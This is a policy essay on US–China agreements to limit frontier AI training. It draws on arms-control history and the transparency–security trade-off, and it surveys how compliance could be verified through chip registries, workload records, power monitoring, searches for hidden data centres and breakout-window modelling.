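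Rented computing is safer for the seller, who can switch it off. Another possibility is hardware that runs models well but trains them badly. Scher and Thiergart suggested linking chips in small groups, perhaps 128 at a time, with very little data able to pass between groups. This would hinder large training runs but still let the system answer users' questions. They proposed it for verification, but it would also suit a payment meant to raise living standards more than military power. The hardware could still add to military power, because armies and weapons laboratories can use existing models too.

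If two countries do research jointly and both receive the same results, neither gains on the other through the results themselves. The leading country would still reveal more of what it knows by working alongside the other. Safety research is the natural place to begin, although some of it also makes models more capable. For example, training models on human feedback began largely as safety research and helped turn language models into popular products.

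**Unequal limits.** Agreements can also set limits that reflect the existing balance of power. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States, Britain and Japan battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan accepted partly because the other two agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and Japan, by then stronger and more aggressive, left the treaty system in 1936.

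SALT I let the Soviet Union keep more missile launchers than the United States, which was ahead in bombers and in missiles with several warheads. The overall balance was defensible, but Congress demanded equal numbers in future treaties. An AI agreement that gave China a higher training limit so that it could partly catch up would probably meet the same objection, even if the United States kept more chips and better models. Negotiators might do better to set equal training limits and offer China rented computing to make up for the remaining difference, in instalments that either side could stop. The American rule of November 2026, which restricts Chinese companies' use of rented chips, would have to change first.

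## How much monitoring states can accept

Neither government would keep to a training limit for long unless it could check that the other was doing the same. Rivals rarely agree on such checks, or on limits of any kind. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, counted about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why states so seldom agree to limit their arms. Although a government can't easily prove what it intends, it can prove what it is building by letting the other side inspect. With enough access, inspectors would catch cheating at once, so neither side would need to trust the other. Inspections would also seem to cost little compared with what arms control could save, since the world spent about $2.7 trillion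 on its militaries in 2016.

Inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Someone who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that the other side can exploit what it learns, and sometimes no arrangement does both. Coe and Vaynman called this the transparency–security trade-off.

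### When inspections can and cannot work

In their model, state B could build a new weapon and state A wants to prevent it. Each round goes as follows:

1. A either makes B a peaceful offer on the issues they dispute or takes a costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
2. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
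3. B secretly chooses whether to try to arm, at a cost of k. The attempt succeeds with probability λ (lambda), and A then finds out.
4. If the attempt fails, A still detects it with probability τ (tau), which is higher if B is open.

Without a deal, B stays closed and tries to arm, and A may respond with war or an arms race. B stays closed because openness would help A in the conflict. It isn't trying to hide its plans, because A already expects it to arm.

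In a deal, A makes B better offers and withdraws them if it catches B cheating. A can rely on its own spies and satellites, without inspections, if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here δ is again the weight of the next round, S is what the two sides save by avoiding arms and conflict, and G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than after punishment. The left side is the most that A can threaten to take away, multiplied by the chance that A finds out about the cheating. The right side is what B can expect to gain by cheating. A must be likely enough to notice cheating that B has no reason to try it, a condition Coe and Vaynman called the transparency requirement.

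Suppose δ is 0.9 and the disputed issues are worth 10 a round, or 100 in total. A conflict now would leave A with 60 and B with 30, and destroy the other 10. With the weapon, B could expect 80. Each attempt to arm costs 2 and has a 10% chance of success. So S is 10 and G is 50, and the condition holds if τ is at least about 20%. If A's satellites and spies would detect only 10% of attempts, the two sides need inspections.

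Inspections must also meet the security requirement that B's openness not help A so much that A would rather attack than keep the deal. In this example, a deal is possible as long as inspections raise A's payoff from conflict from 60 to no more than about 67. Beyond that, no division of the 100 satisfies both sides, because either A does better by attacking while B is exposed, or B does better by expelling the inspectors and arming.

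The table shows what happens if each extra percentage point of detection raises A's payoff from conflict and lowers B's by the same amount.

| Shift per extra point of detection | Lowest τ that deters B | Highest τ that is safe for B | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | No upper limit | Yes |
| 0.25 | 24% | 39% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 32% | 24% | No |

In the last row, A needs to catch at least 32% of attempts, but B can't safely allow more than 24%. No level of openness meets both limits, although both sides would gain from a deal. The lowest useful τ also rises down the table, because the better A would do in a conflict, the more it wants for itself and the less it can offer B.

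The top row illustrates Coe and Vaynman's most surprising result, that a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals nothing else of military use, however tempting it is to cheat. Without a deal, B would arm anyway, so a deal with perfect monitoring leaves A no worse prepared and saves both sides money until B cheats.

The result depends on rounds being short, so that B can't get far in any one of them. This assumption fits uranium enrichment better than an AI system that might improve itself very quickly. The model also assumes that A never mistakes compliance for cheating. Occasional false alarms would not change the result much, but frequent ones would make deals harder to sustain.

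### Iraq's palaces

After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors went to Iraq to make sure it gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 and had no such weapons left by the time the United States invaded in 2003. Yet it kept obstructing the inspectors, which American officials took as a sign that it had something to hide.

Iraq was hiding information about Saddam Hussein's security, not weapons. The United States was trying to get him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide a weapons programme, so inspectors had to see them, but he also lived in them. The office in charge of his personal security was the same one that had concealed the weapons programmes. Nearly all the inspections that Iraq obstructed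 involved sites of this kind. Coe and Vaynman's account draws on research by Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for the usual explanation, that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran.

Other scholars have argued that inspectors could never have proved to Washington that Iraq had no hidden programme. Coe and Vaynman replied that the Iraq Survey Group did prove this after the invasion, at modest cost. But the group was working in an occupied country, with far more access than any government would grant voluntarily. Iraq is also an extreme case because inspectors rarely work for a government that is trying to overthrow the one they are inspecting.

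The Iraq case also shows that handing inspections to a neutral body doesn't always protect a state's secrets. In principle, such a body could report only whether a state was complying and keep everything else to itself. But American spies infiltrated the inspections in Iraq even though the inspectors worked for the UN.

### Why the Washington Naval Treaty covered battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspections. It limited the number, size and guns of large warships, which took years to build, usually in the open. An American assessment described the battleship as "easy to count and difficult to hide." Spies could miss a few extra tons, but the British Admiralty thought any large excess would soon be discovered. The other powers would then have had time to respond.

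The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but didn't agree on any. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have kept track of both, as Allied inspectors had done in defeated Germany. But Britain had let its stocks of war material run down, even though it had promised to defend France against a German attack. The First Lord of the Admiralty feared that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard." The United States worried about what Japan would learn from inspections about American defences in the Philippines.

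Coe and Vaynman found little sign in British and American records that governments limited battleships because they saw them as offensive weapons. Each government tended to argue that the weapons it relied on most were defensive.

The interwar powers could also have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could then have checked compliance without having to distinguish lorries used by the army from those used by businesses. No government would have given up lorries for this, but the idea matters for AI because a ceiling on all large training runs works in the same way, and governments might conceivably accept the burden on civilian users.

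### Satellites and inspectors in the Cold War

As early as 1951, the CIA noted in an estimate that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but expose more American secrets. In 1964 the two countries discussed freezing their missile forces. The Americans asked for inspections and the Soviets refused, but the Americans privately doubted that they could accept such inspections themselves.

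SALT I succeeded eight years later, partly because satellites had improved. A satellite could count silos and submarines but not the missiles inside them, so the negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles.

| Agreement | What it limited | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) and SALT II (1979) | Long-range nuclear forces, mostly by counting launchers | Satellites and other national intelligence |
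| INF Treaty (1987) | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors, a sensor at a factory gate, and satellites |
| START I (1991) and New START (2010) | Long-range nuclear forces | Satellites, plus inspections of specific military sites |

The INF Treaty needed inspectors because the missiles it covered were small and travelled on mobile launchers, often at night. Washington first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere." Then American officials considered what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States, including stealth technology and radar. Some called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let the Soviets inspect a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA suggested doing without inspections.

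The negotiators settled for less. One Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had identical first stages but different second stages, so American engineers designed a scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage inside its closed canister. The Soviets later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the treaty permitted. Inspectors could also check declared stocks, watch missiles being destroyed and make some visits at short notice.

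Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about what they needed to keep secret. In a 1986 debate over inspections of conventional forces, the head of the general staff objected that the Americans would "see all that shame," meaning the disorder of Soviet divisions in Europe. The political leadership overruled him because it had decided that inspections would embarrass the army without weakening the country.

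Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, and infer that the trade-off explains many failures. This is plausible, but a government that doesn't want a deal can also use the risk of spying as an excuse, and one that wants to look cooperative can demand inspections it expects the other side to refuse. Coe and Vaynman say the United States sometimes made such demands. The private records on Iraq and interwar Britain are therefore better evidence than what negotiators said to each other.

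### When rivals take the risk

The trade-off helps explain which agreements are possible, but not why governments reach them when they do. In a book, Vaynman looks for the reason in domestic politics. When a rival gets a new leader or its government runs into trouble at home, other states become less sure how it will behave. Vaynman argues that this uncertainty can help cooperation in one of two ways, though most scholars expect it to hurt.

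States that used to trust each other may hedge by turning an informal understanding into a written agreement with light monitoring. If states that were sure their rival would cheat become less certain, they may risk an agreement, but only with intensive monitoring. For example, a government that sees a 90% chance that its rival is strongly tempted to cheat won't bother to negotiate, but if its estimate falls to 50%, it may find a deal worth trying.

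The United States and the Soviet Union took a risk when they agreed to the INF Treaty, and neither needed to believe that the other had become friendly. The US government couldn't tell whether the new Soviet leaders meant what they said. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers, meanwhile, were studying Ronald Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republicans' losses in the 1986 midterms.

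If Vaynman is right, a new American president in 2029 could create an opportunity for an AI agreement even if nobody knew what that president would do. But the United States and China already distrust each other, so they would want intensive monitoring, which makes the trade-off hardest to escape.

### Telling military from civilian technology

Whether monitoring is safe depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argued that two properties matter most.

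**Distinguishability** is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. It depends on whether the two look different, whether states develop and deploy them differently, and how quickly a state can convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, states need more intrusive monitoring.

**Integration** is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to spread. Inspecting a widely used technology is dangerous because it gives access to many other secrets. For example, an inspector who visits a drone factory to look for armed drones may also learn about unarmed military drones and commercial designs.

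| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Modest prospects: warships, aircraft, artillery. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects: nuclear and chemical technology. States accept intrusive inspections of a narrow set of activities | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970. Agreements almost never form |

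A technology's military and civilian uses can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1962, American intelligence found that Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in underground silos, while larger space rockets took off from well-known centres. Vaynman and Volpe thought this change helped make SALT I possible, independently of improvements in satellites.

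As satellites grew more capable, it became harder to tell what they were for. For example, a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted to count the American space shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans could not prove that it wasn't one without revealing too much.

Nuclear inspections are an example of the monitoring states will accept when it reveals few secrets. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and only inspectors can tell which it is doing. In 1967, West Germany worried that inspectors would steal its industrial secrets, but it did not expect them to learn much about its army.

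### How strong is the evidence for a dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or weapons platform. They split the resulting 24 technologies into 29 episodes because some changed over time. They used a codebook to score each one as high or low on both properties, then examined agreements, failed talks and internal government documents. They judged that 23 episodes strongly supported the theory, one supported it moderately and five were neutral.

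That is a good record, but the same two scholars scored the technologies and judged the results. The dead zone contains only five episodes, including motor vehicles, which few governments are likely to have wanted to limit. The only agreement in the zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification procedures.

Vaynman and Volpe also left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors and electricity. This was sensible, because states had little reason to limit those technologies and including them would have made the theory look better than it is. But much military AI is of this kind, so when they extended their theory to AI, they applied it to something unlike most of their cases.

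### Which part of AI to limit

They were pessimistic about AI, which their argument places in the dead zone. Military and civilian systems will probably look alike from outside, so inspectors would need to see how they work inside. Few governments would allow this, because armies and companies will use AI for so many things.

Vaynman and Volpe suggested limiting what states do with AI rather than what they possess. States can often observe the effects of an action without inspecting the technology behind it, although only after the harm has occurred. Limits on behaviour can still be hard to verify. The Shenzhen understanding is about behaviour, but a foreign government that sees a missile strike can't tell whether a human approved it.

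*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) offers the other reading, which starts from the hardware. It applies the theory to each stage of an AI system's life, from the inputs to the finished product. A model that helps doctors make diagnoses could also help medics on a battlefield, and a customer service model could do intelligence analysis. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, thought compute was the most promising input to monitor, though the same chips can run climate models or military simulations.

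Katzke and Futerman agreed that controls on AI in general would probably fail, but were much more hopeful about controls on superintelligence. Developing it would probably take the largest data centres, which satellites can find. And because it doesn't exist yet, no one has built it into their army or economy. By this argument, states should limit the development of the most capable general models and leave drones and cyber weapons to separate agreements.

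Another advantage of a ceiling on training is that it applies to everyone. Inspectors would only have to check whether a training run was over the limit, not whether it was for a hospital or an army.

Still, a large data centre is more like a uranium enrichment plant than a battleship. The site is easier to find than it is to know what goes on inside, because the same chips can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, and the building looks the same from above either way. If this comparison is right, an AI agreement would need inspectors or some substitute for them, and whether states accepted them would depend on what else was in the building.

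AI inspections might expose a lot of valuable research. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that nuclear inspectors can do their work without seeing much research of value, and that it is unclear whether AI inspectors could do the same. Companies may object to inspections as strongly as armies do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets. The paper recommends inspecting only the largest computing clusters.

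Governments could ease the trade-off before they negotiate. Katzke and Futerman advised keeping training clusters away from the computers that run military AI, and Scher and Thiergart wanted AI data centres kept separate from other data centres and from sensitive military sites. This would be much cheaper while companies are still choosing where to build. The 2015 agreement with Iran relied on a similar separation. Inspectors closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb.

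In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) objected to the focus on compute, arguing that a state can build dangerous military systems with specialised data, efficient algorithms and ordinary hardware, so limits on large training runs cover only the systems that need the most compute. This is a strong argument against relying on a compute ceiling to control military AI, but a much weaker one against using a ceiling to prevent superintelligence, if superintelligence does require enormous clusters.

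That condition may not last. Katzke and Futerman acknowledged that control would become harder if developers learned to spread a training run across many sites, or to train equally capable models with much less compute. Inspectors could then no longer focus on the largest data centres, and would have to visit many ordinary ones where companies and armies keep other secrets.

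## Checking compliance with limits on AI

A trained AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and a better training method may be an idea in someone's head. Inspectors cannot easily count either. Chips are easier to count, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them and a few companies control the supply. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. Most proposals for checking limits on AI therefore start with compute.

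The same chips can be used to train a model or to answer customers' questions, so inspectors have to combine several observations, each of which provides only part of the evidence they need.

| Observation | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite image of large cooling equipment | A big data centre probably stands there | Whether it holds AI chips, and what they do |
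| Chip count and serial numbers | The declared chips are present | How the operator uses them; chips elsewhere |
| Electricity use | Whether the chips are busy, and perhaps whether they are training | Which model they are working on |
| Sealed records of the work | The operator has not changed its account since | Whether the account was true |
| Repeating a sample of the work | The recorded work took place | Work that the operator never recorded |
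| Interviews with staff | People's accounts agree or conflict | What a small, loyal group is hiding |

### One training run, from registration to finding

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the inspectors' task into checking four claims: that the declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared chips. A cheating state will fake whichever claim is easiest to fake, so the system is about as reliable as the weakest of the four checks.

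Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A company with 2,000 H100 chips wants to train a model with half that amount, which would take about a week at 40% of the chips' peak speed. The check could go like this:

1. **Registration.** The company declares its chips, their serial numbers and their location. The registry follows each new chip from the factory and records every later sale.
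2. **Site inspection.** Inspectors count the chips, compare a random sample with the registry, and install cameras so that nobody can move chips unnoticed.
3. **Records.** During training, the company saves its code, its data and regular snapshots of the model. It gives the inspectors only a hash of each record, a short string that would no longer match if anyone altered the record.
4. **Repetition.** The inspectors later pick some stretches of training at random. A data centre that both sides trust starts from one snapshot, repeats the work and checks that it arrives at the next.
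5. **Accounting.** The inspectors add up the verified work and compare it with everything the chips could have done.

Inspectors do not need to repeat much of the recorded work to detect false records. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are (Cankaya, Kryś et al., *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026).

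Accounting for the chips' time is harder. The company could break the limit by secretly continuing to train its declared model, which would take another 350,000 chip-hours. The site has 1.44 million chip-hours in a month, so in the first month the inspectors can rule this out by accounting for a little over three-quarters of them. Over a year the site has 17.5 million, and the inspectors would have to account for 98%. Honest companies can fall short of that. Scher and Thiergart gave the example of a company that declares 10²⁵ operations when its chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵, because they repeated some calculations to save memory.

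If the numbers add up, the inspectors can report that this site complied. If they don't, Baker and colleagues suggested first asking for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and perhaps a temporary shutdown.

### How far away the tools are

Studies from 2024 and 2025 worked out what a system for checking compliance with limits on AI would need. Scher and Thiergart surveyed the possible tools. Baker and colleagues grouped them into six layers: security features inside the chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat undetected. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford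 Martin School, examined which kinds of agreement states could check at all.

*Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) focuses on a small secure processor that sits beside an AI chip in a sealed enclosure, which disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could report on the chip's work or block forbidden work, and governments could update the rules later.

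| Study | Rule to check | Assumed cheat | Exists today | Still to develop | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | No large training run on known chips | A state willing to spend billions, with the chips in its hands | Registries, inspections, cameras | Trusted data centres, tamper-proof devices | From under one year to five, depending on the tool |
| Baker and colleagues | Rules on models, data or code that involve thousands of chips for months | A state determined to hide violations | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence | Secure chips, network devices, sensors and ways to analyse their data | "Eventually", if research succeeds |
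| Harack and colleagues | Rules on computing in data centres, among other agreements | A secretive state that can train across many small sites | Confidential-computing features on some chips | Network devices, a neutral data centre | A few years of serious effort |
| Aarne and Petrie | Rules that the device reports on or enforces | A state that tampers with devices or their production | Commercial and open-source security parts | A trusted processor and enclosure, supervised factories | Basic version fairly quickly, high assurance later |

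The main disagreement is over how much to rely on the AI chips themselves. Baker and colleagues doubted that the chips could be relied on, because low-budget researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and hardware flaws often can't be repaired. If a flaw meant replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each, it would cost $120 billion. Harack and colleagues thought separate devices might be ready after several months of focused work, whereas new features inside chips would take years to spread.

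The device that Aarne and Petrie favour avoids part of this problem because engineers could add it to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a version that reports a chip's location would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. Rival governments would still have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggested that each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the processors gave different results.

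These four studies share contributors, so their opinions are not independent. Aarne and Scher also worked on the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and the RAND paper. The studies' timetables also assume that governments want the tools. Harack and colleagues judged that compliance with rules on data-centre computing could not be verified at the time, but could be after five years of serious effort. If that effort had begun when the report appeared in July 2025, the tools would be ready in 2030, well before Plan A's pause in 2035.

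### Tests in 2026

Some of the tools have now been tested in experiments. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson attached a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip in November and recorded 23 hours of current. The monitoring software learned only the patterns of permitted work, which here meant answering users' questions or standing idle. It then flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds.

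In earlier tests, software learned from examples to recognise AI training. According to Kimpson, two such systems from 2026 were right 97% and 98% of the time, but detection fell as low as 43% against some disguises that were not in the examples. Teaching software to recognise permitted work instead seems better, because inspectors do not have to guess how someone might cheat.

If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording permitted work, the monitor may later miss hidden training and raise no alarm. Inspectors can test the monitor with a training job they know about, though Kimpson found that this does not expose every corrupted recording. If inspectors simply forget to record one kind of permitted work, they will notice because the monitor will raise alarms almost constantly.

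The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the simulated cheat did not adapt to the detector. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 10,000 chips each had a sensor with that error rate, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They could look for many chips raising alarms at once, which a large training run would cause, but a test on one chip cannot show how well that would work.

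Work on network devices is at an earlier stage. Cankaya and colleagues published a design for a device that hashes all data entering or leaving a data centre, and estimated that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out through the network, though it would not stop the training itself. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a fuller system that engineers could quickly fit to existing data centres. Amodo, the engineering firm that hosted Kimpson's chip, describes a pilot system of roughly this kind in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

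Few people are working on ways to check compliance with limits on AI. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described "a small group of engineers". But interest extends beyond the West. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), co-written by Chinese researchers, examined what the two countries could check together.

### Proving compliance without showing the model

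Scher and Thiergart thought that governments might one day guard model weights as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. The best verification methods therefore try to let inspectors find out whether a state is complying without seeing the underlying data.

In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the inspectors receive only hashes and cannot work out the original data from them. An optical splitter copies everything sent to the inspectors, so the company can confirm that nothing else is leaking. When the inspectors challenge a record, the company sends the data to a separate secure facility, which repeats the work and reports whether the result matched.

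Another method, confidential computing, uses features that some AI chips already have. Two parties agree on a program and each supplies encrypted data. The chip runs the program and releases only the result, with a digital signature to prove which program it ran. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology, but these were friendly parties. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that the method requires trust in whoever designed and made the chip, so China would often have to trust Nvidia, and the United States might have to trust Huawei.

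If these methods work, they would ease the transparency–security trade-off considerably. They would probably reassure companies worried about trade secrets more than armies worried about attack, because inspectors would still learn where the chips are and how much power they use. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar exposure when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. But a neutral data centre would handle both countries' most valuable models, which would make it a very attractive target for spies. The UN inspections in Iraq showed that spies can get into neutral bodies.

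### What inspectors could confirm today

Inspectors could already count chips, watch them with cameras and confirm that a data centre has no power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Governments could also set up whistleblower programmes and interviews without new technology.

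Neither of two rival governments could confirm what the other's busy chips were computing unless it was allowed to read the other's code. Scher and Thiergart pointed out that more access can often make up for missing technology, but few governments would grant this much access. A pause that began now would therefore probably mean switching data centres off. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reached the same conclusion. Better tools would let data centres do permitted work during a pause, which would make the pause much cheaper and so easier for both governments to accept.

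American export controls on AI chips offer a chance to practise checking compliance. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends tools such as video inspections of foreign data centres and audits of how much computing cloud companies sell to each customer, partly as a trial for later agreements. The practice would be useful because smugglers evade the present controls on a large scale. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cited an estimate that they took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

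### Sites that nobody declares

Even a perfect check on declared chips does little good if a government has enough undeclared chips to break the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that they focused more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones.

Epoch AI, a research group, counted 20.2 million leading AI chips in the world. It had traced 15.7 million to their owners but had located the buildings for only 15% of the total, because it had looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten, who used these figures, thought that further work would trace many of the rest and leave roughly a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to track, because a registry could record their locations from the factory onward.

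Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100 chips, because of their large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment similar to a hotel's or a hospital's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Intelligence agencies may do better than these public methods, but a government trying to hide a site would also be harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

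How much this matters depends on the limit. Bans in the proposals compared start at anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach three of those limits at 40% of peak speed.

| Hidden H100s | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

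With a training limit of 10²⁷ operations, inspectors only need to look for very large hidden sites, which are the easiest to find. With a limit of 10²⁴, a site too small for satellites to identify could exceed the limit in a month. A lower limit prevents a larger share of dangerous training, but inspectors could check compliance only by searching very thoroughly for chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, which has the lowest limit, would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s.

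### Small clusters, research and copied models

A high limit on training compute would not stay safe. If the compute needed to train a given model keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁴ in less than seven years. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run across many sites, so tracking chips is a better approach than searching for buildings. Baker and colleagues accepted that no system could prevent violations forever, but thought one could give people time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

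The research that makes training more efficient is even harder to monitor. A researcher can test some ideas on a few chips, and a data centre's records will not show what people work out on paper. The best evidence would come from people. Scher and Thiergart suggested keeping track of the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI or to making its chips. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models, so a secret project of that size would have many potential whistleblowers. But a secret project will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

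Limits on training also don't stop a state from running a stolen or openly published model. Good security can keep a model from leaving a monitored data centre, but Aarne and Petrie warned that a thief might need to compromise only one device to get it out. Inspectors would then have to find the chips running it or training it further. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would ban using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further, and a single container of 100 H100s could perform that many in about a month.

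## Time to respond to a secret advance

Inspectors who discover a secret training run help only if the other government still has time to respond. In 1989, American officials assessing how to verify the START missile treaty listed timely countermeasures as a separate requirement, in addition to collecting information and judging whether a violation mattered strategically.

The response window is the time in which a government can still respond effectively to a breakout. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, worked out how long that window might be during a pause in AI development, and how much monitoring the pause would therefore need.

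### The gamble a cheating state takes

The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind it. They agree to stop making their AI more capable for 36 months while continuing safety research, much as in Plan A's five-year pause. Either can then advance in secret.

Gan, an economist, assigned each country a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for strategic control. The countries split control equally unless one breaks out successfully and takes all of it. A catastrophe reduces both values to zero. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's total, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

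| Outcome | Chance of catastrophe | Value if there is none | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| DC | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| DD | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| CD | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a Prisoners' Dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. With monitoring, a country that breaks out is gambling. If its rival finds out in time, the rival restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. If not, the cheat gets 3.2. Keeping the agreement pays 2.5, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches

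(DC − CC)/(DC − DD) = 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

The same fraction sets the lowest discount factor at which a grim trigger works. It is low here because a cheater has much more to lose than to gain.

A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds as the model assumes. A government that attempted a secret advance anyway would have a 68% chance of success. Other governments might find that risk hard to accept, and reducing it would be expensive.

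### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

Let m be the average number of times per month that monitoring would expose a breakout in progress. Over a window of w months, the chance of exposing it at least once is 1 − e^(−mw). That reaches 32% when mw is 0.383, which is the natural logarithm of (DC − DD)/(CC − DD). Deterrence therefore requires

m ≥ 0.383/w.

With a 12-month window, the monthly detection rate m has to be at least 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to expose a breakout, but they would expose enough breakouts within 12 months that cheating would leave a state worse off on average.

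m also has an upper limit, because monitoring reduces the value of cooperation to each country by 27m. Before that reduction, cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so a country would rather race if m were above 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

Both limits can hold only if w is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months, which is the critical window. If w is shorter, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter a breakout exceeds the value of the agreement.

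The upper limit also means the governments might have to tolerate a large risk of a successful breakout. With a 12-month window, cutting that risk from 68% to 10% would require an m of 0.19, which would cost each government 5.2. The most monitoring they would pay for would catch only 49% of breakouts in time.

The cost of 27m covers only resources and leaves out the security cost of inspections that Coe and Vaynman emphasised. Including it would lower the amount of monitoring each side accepts and so lengthen the critical window. Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. In practice, a government would have to decide whether an alarm was real before abandoning a pause, which would use up part of the window.

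### Why the window shrinks

In the model, the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, which Gan called diffusion. Diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at first. It closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the follower gets closer. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped advancing.

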